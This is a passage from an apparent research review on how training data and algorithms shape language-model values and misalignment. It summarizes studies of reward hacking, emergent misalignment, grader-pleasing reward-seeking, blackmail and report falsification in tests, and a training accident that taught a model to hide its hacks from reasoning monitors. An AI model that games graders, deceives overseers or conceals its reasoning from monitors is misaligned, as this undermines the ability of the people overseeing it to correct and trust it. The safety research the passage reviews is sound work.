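The safety scores also depend on the model's ability to write a suitable response. At the highest learning rates, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form responses, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. A lower safety score after fine-tuning at a high learning rate may therefore partly reflect a general decline in the model's writing.

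## Experiments that measure values and misalignment under different training algorithms

Training a model on chemistry or law can weaken its refusals and truthfulness as a side effect. Training models on opinions and changing only the algorithm tests the algorithm's effect on values more directly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) does this with PPO, DPO and SimPO, using the same preference pairs for all three.

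### Scoring a stance

The researchers started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier project. They dropped purely factual ones, such as a question about the current immigration rate, and kept 550 questions that call for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration. There are 50 questions on each of 11 topics.

A model answers each question five times. GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. Averaging these estimates over all the answers on a topic gives an average probability for each stance. If support for immigration rises from 0.20 to 0.35 during training, the shift is 0.15.

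The scoring seems reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched GPT-4o's label in 93% of 25,000 cases. But refusals count as neutral, and an opinion in a short answer is weak evidence of how a model would act.

Every model went through SFT before preference optimization, and the SFT data had a large effect. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its neutrality on immigration by 0.38. Training it on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. The models picked up stances already in the data. On the tested topics, 72.3% of the WildChat examples were neutral, many of them refusals, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The WildChat run was more than five times as long as the Alpaca run, but nearly all of the shift happened in the first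 tenth of it, so length probably doesn't explain the difference.

### The same pairs under three algorithms

In widely used preference datasets, the better and worse answers differ mostly in style and rarely in stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore had a larger model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one condition they marked the supporting answer as better, and in the other they reversed the labels.

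When the WildChat version of Llama-3-3B was trained with answers supporting immigration preferred, its support for immigration rose by 0.53 under DPO and 0.15 under SimPO, while the change under PPO was 0.00. The table shows Llama's shift toward the preferred stance in all four conditions, for immigration and averaged over the 11 topics.

| SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
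| WildChat | Support | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Alpaca | Support | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.02 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.27 | −0.02 / 0.02 |

The paper's main text describes the 0.46 in the second row as a shift in support, but its appendix lists it as a rise in opposition, which makes more sense.

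The first two rows are good evidence that a developer's choice of algorithm can change the opinions a model expresses. They don't establish the researchers' suggestion that PPO always preserves a model's values, and in the last row PPO moved the model further than DPO did. The last row should be read with some caution, because the appendix lists exactly the same shifts for Qwen3-4B as for Llama when both start from Alpaca. At least one set must be a copying error, and it is unclear which model the numbers belong to.

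The ranking also changes with the preference data. With UltraFeedback, an ordinary dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO, 0.01 under DPO and 0.27 under SimPO.

### Do the loss functions explain the differences?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty. They used a penalty strength β of 0.05 and found that smaller values allowed larger shifts, so the null result depends on the choice of β.

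Even at β = 0.05, the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation. By the earlier exp(r/β) formula, if a supporting answer earns one point more than a neutral one, the best policy multiplies the odds of supporting by e²⁰, or about 500 million. A fully trained model would therefore almost always support immigration, but PPO probably stopped far short of that point.

One possible reason is that PPO trains on the model's own answers, and a model that mostly declines to take sides produces few supporting or opposing answers for the reward to distinguish. The reward model was also trained on pairs in which both answers took a side, so its scores for neutral answers may not have been very informative. The Alpaca model took sides more often, which would help explain why PPO could change it.

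At the first step of DPO, the model is identical to its frozen copy, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair gets the same weight, whatever probability the model gives the preferred answer. The formula therefore doesn't imply the researchers' claim that the gradient is strongest when the starting model already gives the preferred answer a high probability.

DPO could still favor familiar stances because the same proportional increase in odds can add more percentage points to a common stance than to a rare one. If training multiplies the odds of a stance by ten, a stance that starts at 30% rises to 81%, while one that starts at 3% rises to only 24%. The WildChat version of Qwen3-4B fits this pattern, with average shifts of 0.44 toward support and 0.23 toward opposition. Llama doesn't, since it moved slightly further toward opposition.

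Bhatia and colleagues also say that a smaller β keeps a DPO model closer to its starting point, which is the reverse of the standard reading. DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one, in log-probability, since training began. The loss falls to about 0.05 when βΔ reaches 3, which requires a gain of 6 if β is 0.5 and a gain of 30 if β is 0.1. A smaller β therefore lets the model move further, as it does in PPO. Bhatia and colleagues report that runs with different values of β confirmed their account. Short runs could produce that result because β also multiplies the gradient, so a smaller β can make each update smaller, although Adam cancels most of this scaling.

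Their explanation for SimPO is that updates fade once the preferred answer leads by the required margin. But when the model exactly meets the margin, SimPO's loss still drives updates at half its maximum strength. With their settings (β = 2 and a margin of 0.5), that strength drops below 5% only when the preferred answer leads by about 1.75 in log-probability per token, or 350 over a 200-token answer. DPO with β = 0.1 reaches the same level once the lead has grown by about 30 over the whole answer, so SimPO should keep updating the model for longer than DPO. Changing the margin also made little difference in their experiments, which would be odd if the margin were what stopped training.

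A simpler explanation is that DPO may have changed the model more because it took larger steps. Its learning rate was 0.00001, 20 times the 0.0000005 used for PPO and SimPO, while the batch size and the number of passes were the same. Running SimPO at DPO's learning rate would test this, as would comparing models that had learned to rank new pairs equally well. The experiment shows that three common recipes can give a model different opinions from the same pairs, but not that the loss functions are responsible.

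### Emergent misalignment from a reward

Wang and colleagues caused emergent misalignment in OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers. This happened even though a reward is a single number, which gives a model much less to copy than the two complete answers in a preference pair.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with RL on insecure code and on health, legal and car-maintenance advice. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. The researchers then tested for misalignment with 44 prompts unrelated to the training tasks, and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malice toward humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

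Models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned as training went on. The researchers plot the rates without giving exact numbers, but report significant misalignment in many of the fields.

The RL results rule out the explanation that emergent misalignment depends on the wording of the training answers. In the SFT experiments, another model was instructed to write the bad answers, so the student might have absorbed a malicious character from their wording. RL involves no such text. Wang and colleagues suggest that models already have an internal representation of general misalignment, which even a crude reward can strengthen. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this: after RL on insecure code, a version of o3-mini without safety training sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

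Wang and colleagues' guess that the starting model matters more under RL could explain why safety training limited the misalignment from RL but not from SFT. Suppose one model gives a callous wrong answer once in 50 attempts and another once in 50,000. In 1,000 samples, the first produces about 20 such answers for the grader to reward, and the second probably produces none. Under SFT, both models would train on the same callous answers from the dataset.

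But the starting model also matters under SFT. Zhang and colleagues, who found that learning-rate schedules made little difference to alignment, recorded models' activations on test questions before fine-tuning. These activations predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how aligned the answers were after fine-tuning. Running both SFT and RL on both versions of one model would test the hypothesis more fairly than running SFT on GPT-4o and RL on o3-mini.

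### Reward hacking and wider misbehavior

Developers are unlikely to reward bad advice deliberately. Reward hacking on programming tasks is a more realistic danger.

Wang and colleagues compared two models from the o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks for the same number of steps. The model trained with a weak grader learned to cheat about 80% of the time, while the one trained with a strict grader almost never tried to cheat. They also used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating.

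All of these models scored 0% on the main misalignment test. But both cheating models were more likely than their honest counterparts to state answers confidently when they lacked the tools to find them, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. So SFT and RL both increased deception here without producing general malice. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because SFT and RL again started from different models.

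In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own RL environments became more broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. In some runs, the prompt described the flaws in the grader and told the model not to exploit them. In others, the model trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the flaws before RL, and the RL prompts didn't mention the flaws.

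The researchers measured misalignment with six tests and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for runs without a KL penalty, including the worst of the prompted runs.

| Model | Source of knowledge about the flaws | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
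| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | Documents | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | Documents | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | Documents | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | Documents | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

All of these models learned to cheat, but their misalignment was uneven across tests. In the worst run, the colleague test accounted for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The two GPT-OSS models never learned to cheat from the documents, so their results don't show what cheating leads to in that setting.

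Some of the misalignment probably didn't come from RL. The documents raised the average misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any RL. Olmo 7B drifted slightly toward misalignment in a control run with the same RL but no flaws to exploit, so exploiting flaws may not fully explain its high scores.

Golechha and colleagues also ran SFT on insecure code with Olmo 32B, which raised its average score by about 4 points. After RL, the same model scored around 6%. The comparison is rough because the SFT figure is a change in score while the RL figure is the score itself, but it doesn't suggest that RL is much safer or much more dangerous than SFT for this model.

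Golechha and colleagues also tried several strengths of KL penalty. Weaker penalties generally let models learn to cheat sooner. With a stronger penalty, models more often wrote reasoning that looked like an honest attempt and then cheated. They suspect that this also reduces misalignment, but they had few runs. In the prompted setting, Olmo 7B scored 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with a penalty of 0.02.

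It would be wrong to put the disagreement with Anthropic's study down to the RL algorithm, because a lot else differed:

- Golechha and colleagues used Olmo and GPT-OSS, whose earlier training differs from Claude's.
- Their tasks came from public programming contests, whereas Anthropic used its production environments.
- They replaced the original judges with a stricter one, after finding that gibberish and confusion sometimes counted as misaligned.
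- They picked most checkpoints by hand, just after cheating reached its peak.

A low score can also mean that the test missed the behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. They gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25.0% with a system prompt that resembled the coding data. Models that learned to cheat through RL might have a similar problem that ordinary conversation would not reveal.

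On-policy training doesn't fully prevent this misalignment. In another experiment, *Conditional misalignment* used a system prompt to make a model give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. Some misalignment still appeared in certain contexts, even though the training text was close to what the model already wrote under that prompt.

### Passing misalignment from teacher to student

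In studies of subliminal learning that use SFT, the teacher both writes the text and supplies the training signal, so it is hard to tell which of the two passes on the hidden trait. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated them by comparing SFT with two kinds of distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's probabilities:

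- In SFT, the student learns to reproduce text written by the teacher.
- In off-policy distillation, the teacher also writes the text, but the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token.
- In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only its probability for each token the student chose.

The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning an aligned model on harmful responses of one narrow type, such as medical advice or summaries of sports articles. The student started as the same aligned model. A filter removed any misaligned responses the teacher wrote, and the student then trained on 240 unrelated prompts, with up to five responses to each. All three methods used the same prompts and number of steps, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

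The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the teachers.

| Model | Teacher | SFT | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |

The gap between SFT and off-policy distillation comes mostly from procedure, because both train on the same filtered text. Suppose a user asks about running on a sprained ankle, and the misaligned teacher gives "rest" a probability of 0.6 and "run" 0.4. If the teacher samples "rest", the filter keeps the answer. An SFT student then trains only on "rest", while a distilled student is also trained to give "run" a probability of 0.4.

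Having the student write the text gave no protection, because the teacher's scores can change the student even when the text is harmless. If the student assigns "rest" a probability of 0.95 and the teacher assigns it 0.6, training lowers the student's probability, even though "rest" is good advice. This also explains why the student became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues removed misaligned responses before the student trained on them during on-policy distillation.

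On-policy training seems to protect models much less in these experiments than in the experiments on forgetting. The results are compatible because a student moves toward whatever behavior its training signal reinforces. Xu and colleagues' students, for example, moved toward their teachers when those teachers had forgotten.

To measure the effect of the data, Askin and colleagues kept the misaligned Llama teachers and replaced the general prompts with mathematics problems. This table uses fewer teachers and test questions than the previous table. The original aligned model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time.

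| Method | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

Changing the prompts altered the rate by 32 to 43 percentage points. Changing the method altered it by at most 14, even though the mathematics set had more than six times as many examples. (Another table in the paper gives 28.0 instead of 31.8 for off-policy distillation on mathematics, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

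The data in these runs mostly served to transmit the teacher's influence. When the researchers distilled the teachers using the mathematics problems' reference answers, which no misaligned model had written, the student still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time.

Another experiment, using Qwen3-14B, varied the teacher and the text it scored separately. One teacher had learned to give harmful medical tutoring and the other to write harmful sports summaries, and each scored either its own text or the other's. With the tutoring teacher, the student's average misalignment was 52.8% on the teacher's own text and 51.7% on the other's. With the summarizing teacher, it was 16.4% and 12.8%. Changing the teacher shifted the rate by more than 35 points, compared with less than 4 points for changing the text.

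Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kinds of question bring out the student's misalignment, while the data determine how much of it transfers to the student. Their results support this, but whether they are evidence for the effect of data or of procedure depends on how one classifies the teacher. It isn't part of the training text, but it carries information from the harmful examples it was trained on. An aligned teacher can restore a misaligned student's good behavior, even when the teacher scores the same harmful responses that made the student misaligned.

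## Evidence from developers' own training runs

AI developers can study training at a scale that the experiments described so far rarely approach, in pipelines that run from pretraining through SFT to long RL on many kinds of task. An effect found in a small model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples might disappear or grow in these pipelines. But a full run is expensive, so developers seldom repeat one with a single change. They also rarely release the data, and they choose which findings to publish, so outsiders usually can't check a result they doubt.

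### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read these steps to catch misbehavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

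During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose a model writes "I can just print the output the test expects" in its reasoning and then does so. A grader that reads the reasoning lowers the reward. In another attempt, the model prints the same output without mentioning the trick in its reasoning, and gets full reward. RL then makes the second behavior more likely, which teaches the model to conceal the trick even though nobody intended that.

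If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. These figures are rough because the solution features are only a sign of hacking, but they suggest that openly discussed hacks fell far less than the 61% drop in terminology implies. The model may have used fewer telltale words even when it discussed a hack, which would cause a monitor that searches for such words to miss more hacks.

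The accident changed the objective and not the tasks, so it is a fairly clean example of an effect of procedure.

In a comparable run whose grader could not see the reasoning, the frequency of hacking-related terms stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in those terms. It doesn't establish that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at exploiting its tasks. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

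### The stage at which Gemini's behavior appears

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran SFT on versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, using Gemini's own mixture of examples. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as RL.

The tests covered several kinds of behavior:

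- In single-prompt dilemmas adapted from Petri, a tool for auditing models, another model judged how often Gemini made the wrong choice and how often it seemed to know it was in a test.
- On harmful prompts, the researchers measured unsafe answers. On harmless prompts that merely looked harmful, they measured refusals.
- In a programming task, Gemini had to speed up an algorithm, and a script it could not edit measured the running time. A judge model recorded how often Gemini cheated.
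- On 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, judge models looked for unwanted behavior in Gemini's reasoning and answers.

The SFT-only and production models had very similar results. The Google DeepMind researchers had not expected this, and they conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. They do not extend the claim to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

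The comparison shows that the behavior is already present after SFT, but the study doesn't test the title's suggestion that SFT as a method is responsible. The behavior could also come from the SFT examples or from pretraining. To separate method from data, the study would have needed a run that applied RL to the same prompts, or one that applied SFT to different examples. The laboratory studies that gave several algorithms the same preference pairs or prompts are better evidence on method, despite their much smaller models.

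The SFT data could also carry the effects of earlier RL. In a follow-up post on why filters for SFT data fail, Google DeepMind discusses removing "rollouts", or model-generated responses. If an RL-trained model wrote some of them, a model trained to imitate them could pick up habits that RL had produced. Hou and colleagues' SFT models similarly picked up the problem-solving methods of a model trained with RL.

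Filtering out the examples that visibly show a trait worked surprisingly poorly. The follow-up examines three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and other models do not: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. If a trait remains after filtering, the rest of the data may still be transmitting it, as in the experiments on subliminal learning. That would make the SFT data both important and hard to clean.

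Similar scores are weaker evidence of similar dispositions when the measurement is noisy. The researchers warn that many of the cases their judges flagged in the user logs are probably false alarms. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of conversations and another in 2%, and the judge wrongly flags another 5% of each model's conversations. The measured rates are then 6% and 7%, which look nearly equal even though one model misbehaves twice as often.

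### Whether earlier data survive later training

Gemini's behavior after SFT apparently survived the later training stages. OpenAI got a different result when it changed the data during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Tomek Korbak and colleagues, March 2026) is unusually well controlled for a study of a realistic pipeline.

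The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions of it. They trained the first on 230,000 synthetic documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI faces a temptation and behaves well, the second on the same number in which the AI behaves badly, and the third on none. All three then went through the same SFT and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training. Afterward, all three scored similarly on tests of science and programming, so general ability can't explain differences in their behavior.

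The researchers then tested the models on situations increasingly unlike the documents:

| Type of test | Difference between the good-AI and bad-AI versions | Compared with no midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Good-AI version more aligned | Good-AI version above, bad-AI version below |
| Conversations | Similar on all but two of the tests | Both as good or better |
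| Tasks in which the model takes actions | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

The two exceptions among the conversation tests were a scenario that tempts a model to blackmail someone, where the good-AI version behaved better, and a benchmark of concern for human well-being, where the bad-AI version did better. Even the multiple-choice gap was smaller than in the earlier academic study that supplied the documents, where models trained on the two kinds of document scored about 75% and 60%. The gap also narrowed on questions from a safety textbook, which were slightly further from the training documents.

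OpenAI suggests, plausibly, that the midtrained models may have done better than those without midtraining because any documents about alignment make the subject more salient to a model, whatever the AI in the story does. But the experiment has no version trained on 340 million tokens about something else, so extra training of any kind might have helped. The researchers also note that midtraining may have made the models better at recognizing tests rather than better behaved.

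For this model and these documents, the content of the midtraining data had little lasting effect on behavior in realistic settings. In both the conversations and the action tasks, more RL had a larger effect than the choice of documents, even though the RL tasks did not target values. Scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail rose as RL went on.

This doesn't show that procedure matters more than data in general. The RL stage used its own data as well as its own method, and 340 million tokens is small compared with a pretraining corpus. A story about a fictional AI also teaches the model less directly than an SFT example, which trains the model's own response to a user. That difference may explain why the SFT stage had such a lasting effect on Gemini. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes another reason to expect some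 effects to survive RL better than others, which it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. If RL mostly amplifies behavior that is already common, a small shift from midtraining can disappear while a large one from SFT persists.

### Siding with the grader

Rising alignment scores during RL are reassuring only if the model behaves well for reasons that will still apply outside the test. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a method for checking this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as behavior that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeker may behave impeccably, without hacking anything, as long as it believes the grader rewards good behavior. A model that skips difficult tests out of learned habit,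 without thinking about a grader, is reward hacking but not reward-seeking.

In one example, a late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Such cases are suggestive but hard to measure systematically, because a model may distrust claims in its prompt, or act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the belief through fine-tuning:

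1. They wrote synthetic papers, news articles and textbooks implying that graders reward one coding style and that another authority prefers the opposite style.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the style in question.

The grader gap is how often a style appears in the copy that believes the grader wants it, minus how often it appears in the copy that believes the other authority wants it. For example, if the first copy uses list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops, 70% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points. A positive gap like this means the model follows the grader more than the other authority, and a negative gap means the reverse. If the model uses list comprehensions equally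 often no matter who wants them, the gap is zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to intermediate checkpoints of one RL run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across three coding styles, the grader gap trended upward from early to late checkpoints, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. When the documents put two of those other authorities in conflict, the average gap stayed small and comparatively flat.

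The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The researchers instilled in the model the belief that the grader rewarded either honesty or finishing the task. Which belief it held made little difference to the early checkpoint's behavior but strongly affected the late checkpoint's honesty.

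Two checks suggest that the method measures what it should. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, and this version had a grader gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a weaker reward hacker based on another open model, Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues also used SFT to make three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which flattered the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. SFT can therefore produce a tendency to follow the grader without RL, if the examples teach it.

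The o3 result is the best evidence so far that a large RL run can change what a model's behavior depends on, not just its capabilities. Its main weakness as evidence about procedure is that the later checkpoints had also seen more RL data. A matched SFT run on the same tasks would help separate the effects of procedure and data. The late checkpoints may also have become better at applying facts from the documents. The comparisons without the grader are evidence against this, but they aren't decisive. If a model followed two authorities equally, their effects would cancel out however well it had learned their preferences.

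The effect may also be specific to some kinds of RL. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers, but the effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that every RL run produces reward-seeking. Evidence from other developers is less direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

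### How unrewarded traits spread

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward o3 for caring about graders. To explain such changes, researchers have begun to treat RL as a form of selection, in which answers that earn more reward become more common and bring their other features with them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation from evolutionary biology describes this exactly. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the average level of the trait is then

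ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + average of ω·Δs.

The covariance is positive if answers that show the trait tend to gain probability. The last term covers changes in the score itself. It is zero for traits that depend only on the text, such as flattery, because the same answer gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it.

For example, suppose a user suggests an answer and RL rewards only correctness:

| Answer | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
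|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct, disagrees | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, agrees with the user | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

Agreement rose from 0.60 to 0.64, and the covariance was 0.04. Agreement was not part of the reward, but it was more common among the correct answers. If it had been equally common among correct and wrong answers, the rate of agreement would not have changed.

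Soubki and colleagues tested this on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained it with RL on multiple-choice arithmetic in which a user suggested an answer, and varied the share of correct suggestions from 10% to 90%. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The covariances, added up over 100 updates, closely matched the measured change.

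That match confirms that the researchers can estimate the terms accurately, but the equation is an identity and would hold for any update. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so the equation can account for a change only after it has happened. The effect of the suggestions is more striking. The algorithm and the reward rule were the same in every condition, so the data determined whether the model learned to defer to the user.

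Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and the researchers tested it on several models and RL pipelines. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies, such as seeking reward, that work across environments, meaning types of task together with their graders.

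Suppose a model can earn reward through a local habit, which works in only one environment, or through a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks. The general strategy starts out 1,000 times rarer than each local habit. Each update adds 0.01 to the softmax scores of both the local habit and the general strategy, and there is enough compute for 1,000 updates.

| Environments | Updates in each | Habit's gain in score | General strategy's gain | General strategy's final probability relative to the habit's |
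|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 19.9 |

With one environment, the rare general strategy never catches up with the habit specific to that environment. With ten, each environment's habit gets only a tenth of the updates, while the general strategy benefits from all of them. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, has a similar trade-off, in which training on more varied environments can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer.

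The calculation assumes that an improvement in the general strategy carries over fully from one environment to the next, and that the model tries the strategy often enough for RL to reinforce it. A strategy that appears once in 1,000 attempts will usually be missing from a group of 16. Both assumptions favor the general strategy, so the calculation overestimates how quickly it would win.

A good general strategy, such as doing what the user asked, also works across environments and would gain as much as reward-seeking from training on 100 of them. Reward-seeking has the advantage when the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted, so the effect of variety in environments on a model's character should depend on how many graders are faulty.

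The number of environments is a property of the data, since a developer who replaces one environment with a hundred, while keeping the algorithm and the number of updates the same, changes only the training examples. The prediction is therefore about how data and procedure interact. Lin and colleagues found that varied prompts also helped SFT models follow new rules, so variety could make a tendency to please the grader more general, as it does with skills.

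## How large procedure effects are next to data effects

Most experiments change either the data or the procedure and keep the other fixed. Comparing their effects requires a study that varies both, because the effect of one can depend on the other. The simplest design is to train four copies of the same model, one for each combination of two datasets and two procedures.

### Two datasets and two procedures

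Suppose a researcher runs this experiment and finds the following rates of misaligned answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Procedure 1 | Procedure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data A | 2% | 10% |
| Data B | 20% | 40% |

Switching from data A to data B adds 18 percentage points under procedure 1 and 30 under procedure 2, so the average data effect is 24 points. Switching from procedure 1 to procedure 2 adds 8 points on data A and 20 on data B, so the average procedure effect is 14 points. The procedure effect is 12 points larger on data B than on data A. This difference is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of the procedure depends on the data.

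Procedure 2 multiplies the rate by 5 on data A but by only 2 on data B, so its effect is larger on data A when measured in multiples, even though it is larger on data B when measured in points. Points are more useful for estimating how many users will get a bad answer, while multiples are more useful for models that rarely misbehave. However, multiples become unreliable when the rate is near zero, because a few more bad answers can double it.

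The answer also depends on which options the researcher tries. Suppose data B is replaced with data C, which gives rates of 3% and 12% (also invented). The average data effect is now 1.5 points and the average procedure effect is 8.5, so the procedure looks almost six times as important as the data. The number of options matters too, because the gap between the best and worst of ten datasets will usually be larger than the gap between two of them. Comparing the ten-dataset gap with the gap between two algorithms therefore tends to make data seem more important.

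The experiment by Askin and colleagues on students of misaligned teachers is a real example of this design, with three training methods and two sets of prompts. Replacing the general prompts with mathematics problems lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 38 points, averaged over the methods. Replacing SFT with off-policy distillation raised the rate by 13.9 points on the general prompts and 6.2 on mathematics, which is an interaction of 7.7 points. But it multiplied the rate by 1.24 in both cases, so measured in multiples there is no interaction. (With the paper's other figure for mathematics, 28.0%, the multiples are 1.24 and 1.09.)

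### Preference data and preference algorithms

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with both DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets. They report that better preference data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8%, and that PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics.

Those two figures are not directly comparable, because the 8% is an improvement over the model before any preference training, while the 2.5% is a gap between two algorithms, measured on a different skill. The full results, where higher scores are better, allow a fairer comparison.

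| Preference data | Overall: DPO, PPO | Safety: DPO, PPO | Truthfulness: DPO, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.8 | 91.8 | 56.6 |
| StackExchange | 56.7, 57.3 | 92.0, 92.6 | 56.2, 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7, 55.9 | 67.3, 79.4 | 58.5, 55.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8, 57.9 | 93.4, 92.8 | 60.0, 58.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4, 58.7 | 93.3, 92.6 | 68.1, 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0, 62.2 | 91.9, 91.8 | 69.3, 71.5 |

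PPO's overall score was 0.7 points higher on average. Two datasets picked at random from the five differ by about 2.8 points on average, whichever algorithm is used. The data effect is therefore about four times as large, even after allowing for there being more datasets than algorithms.

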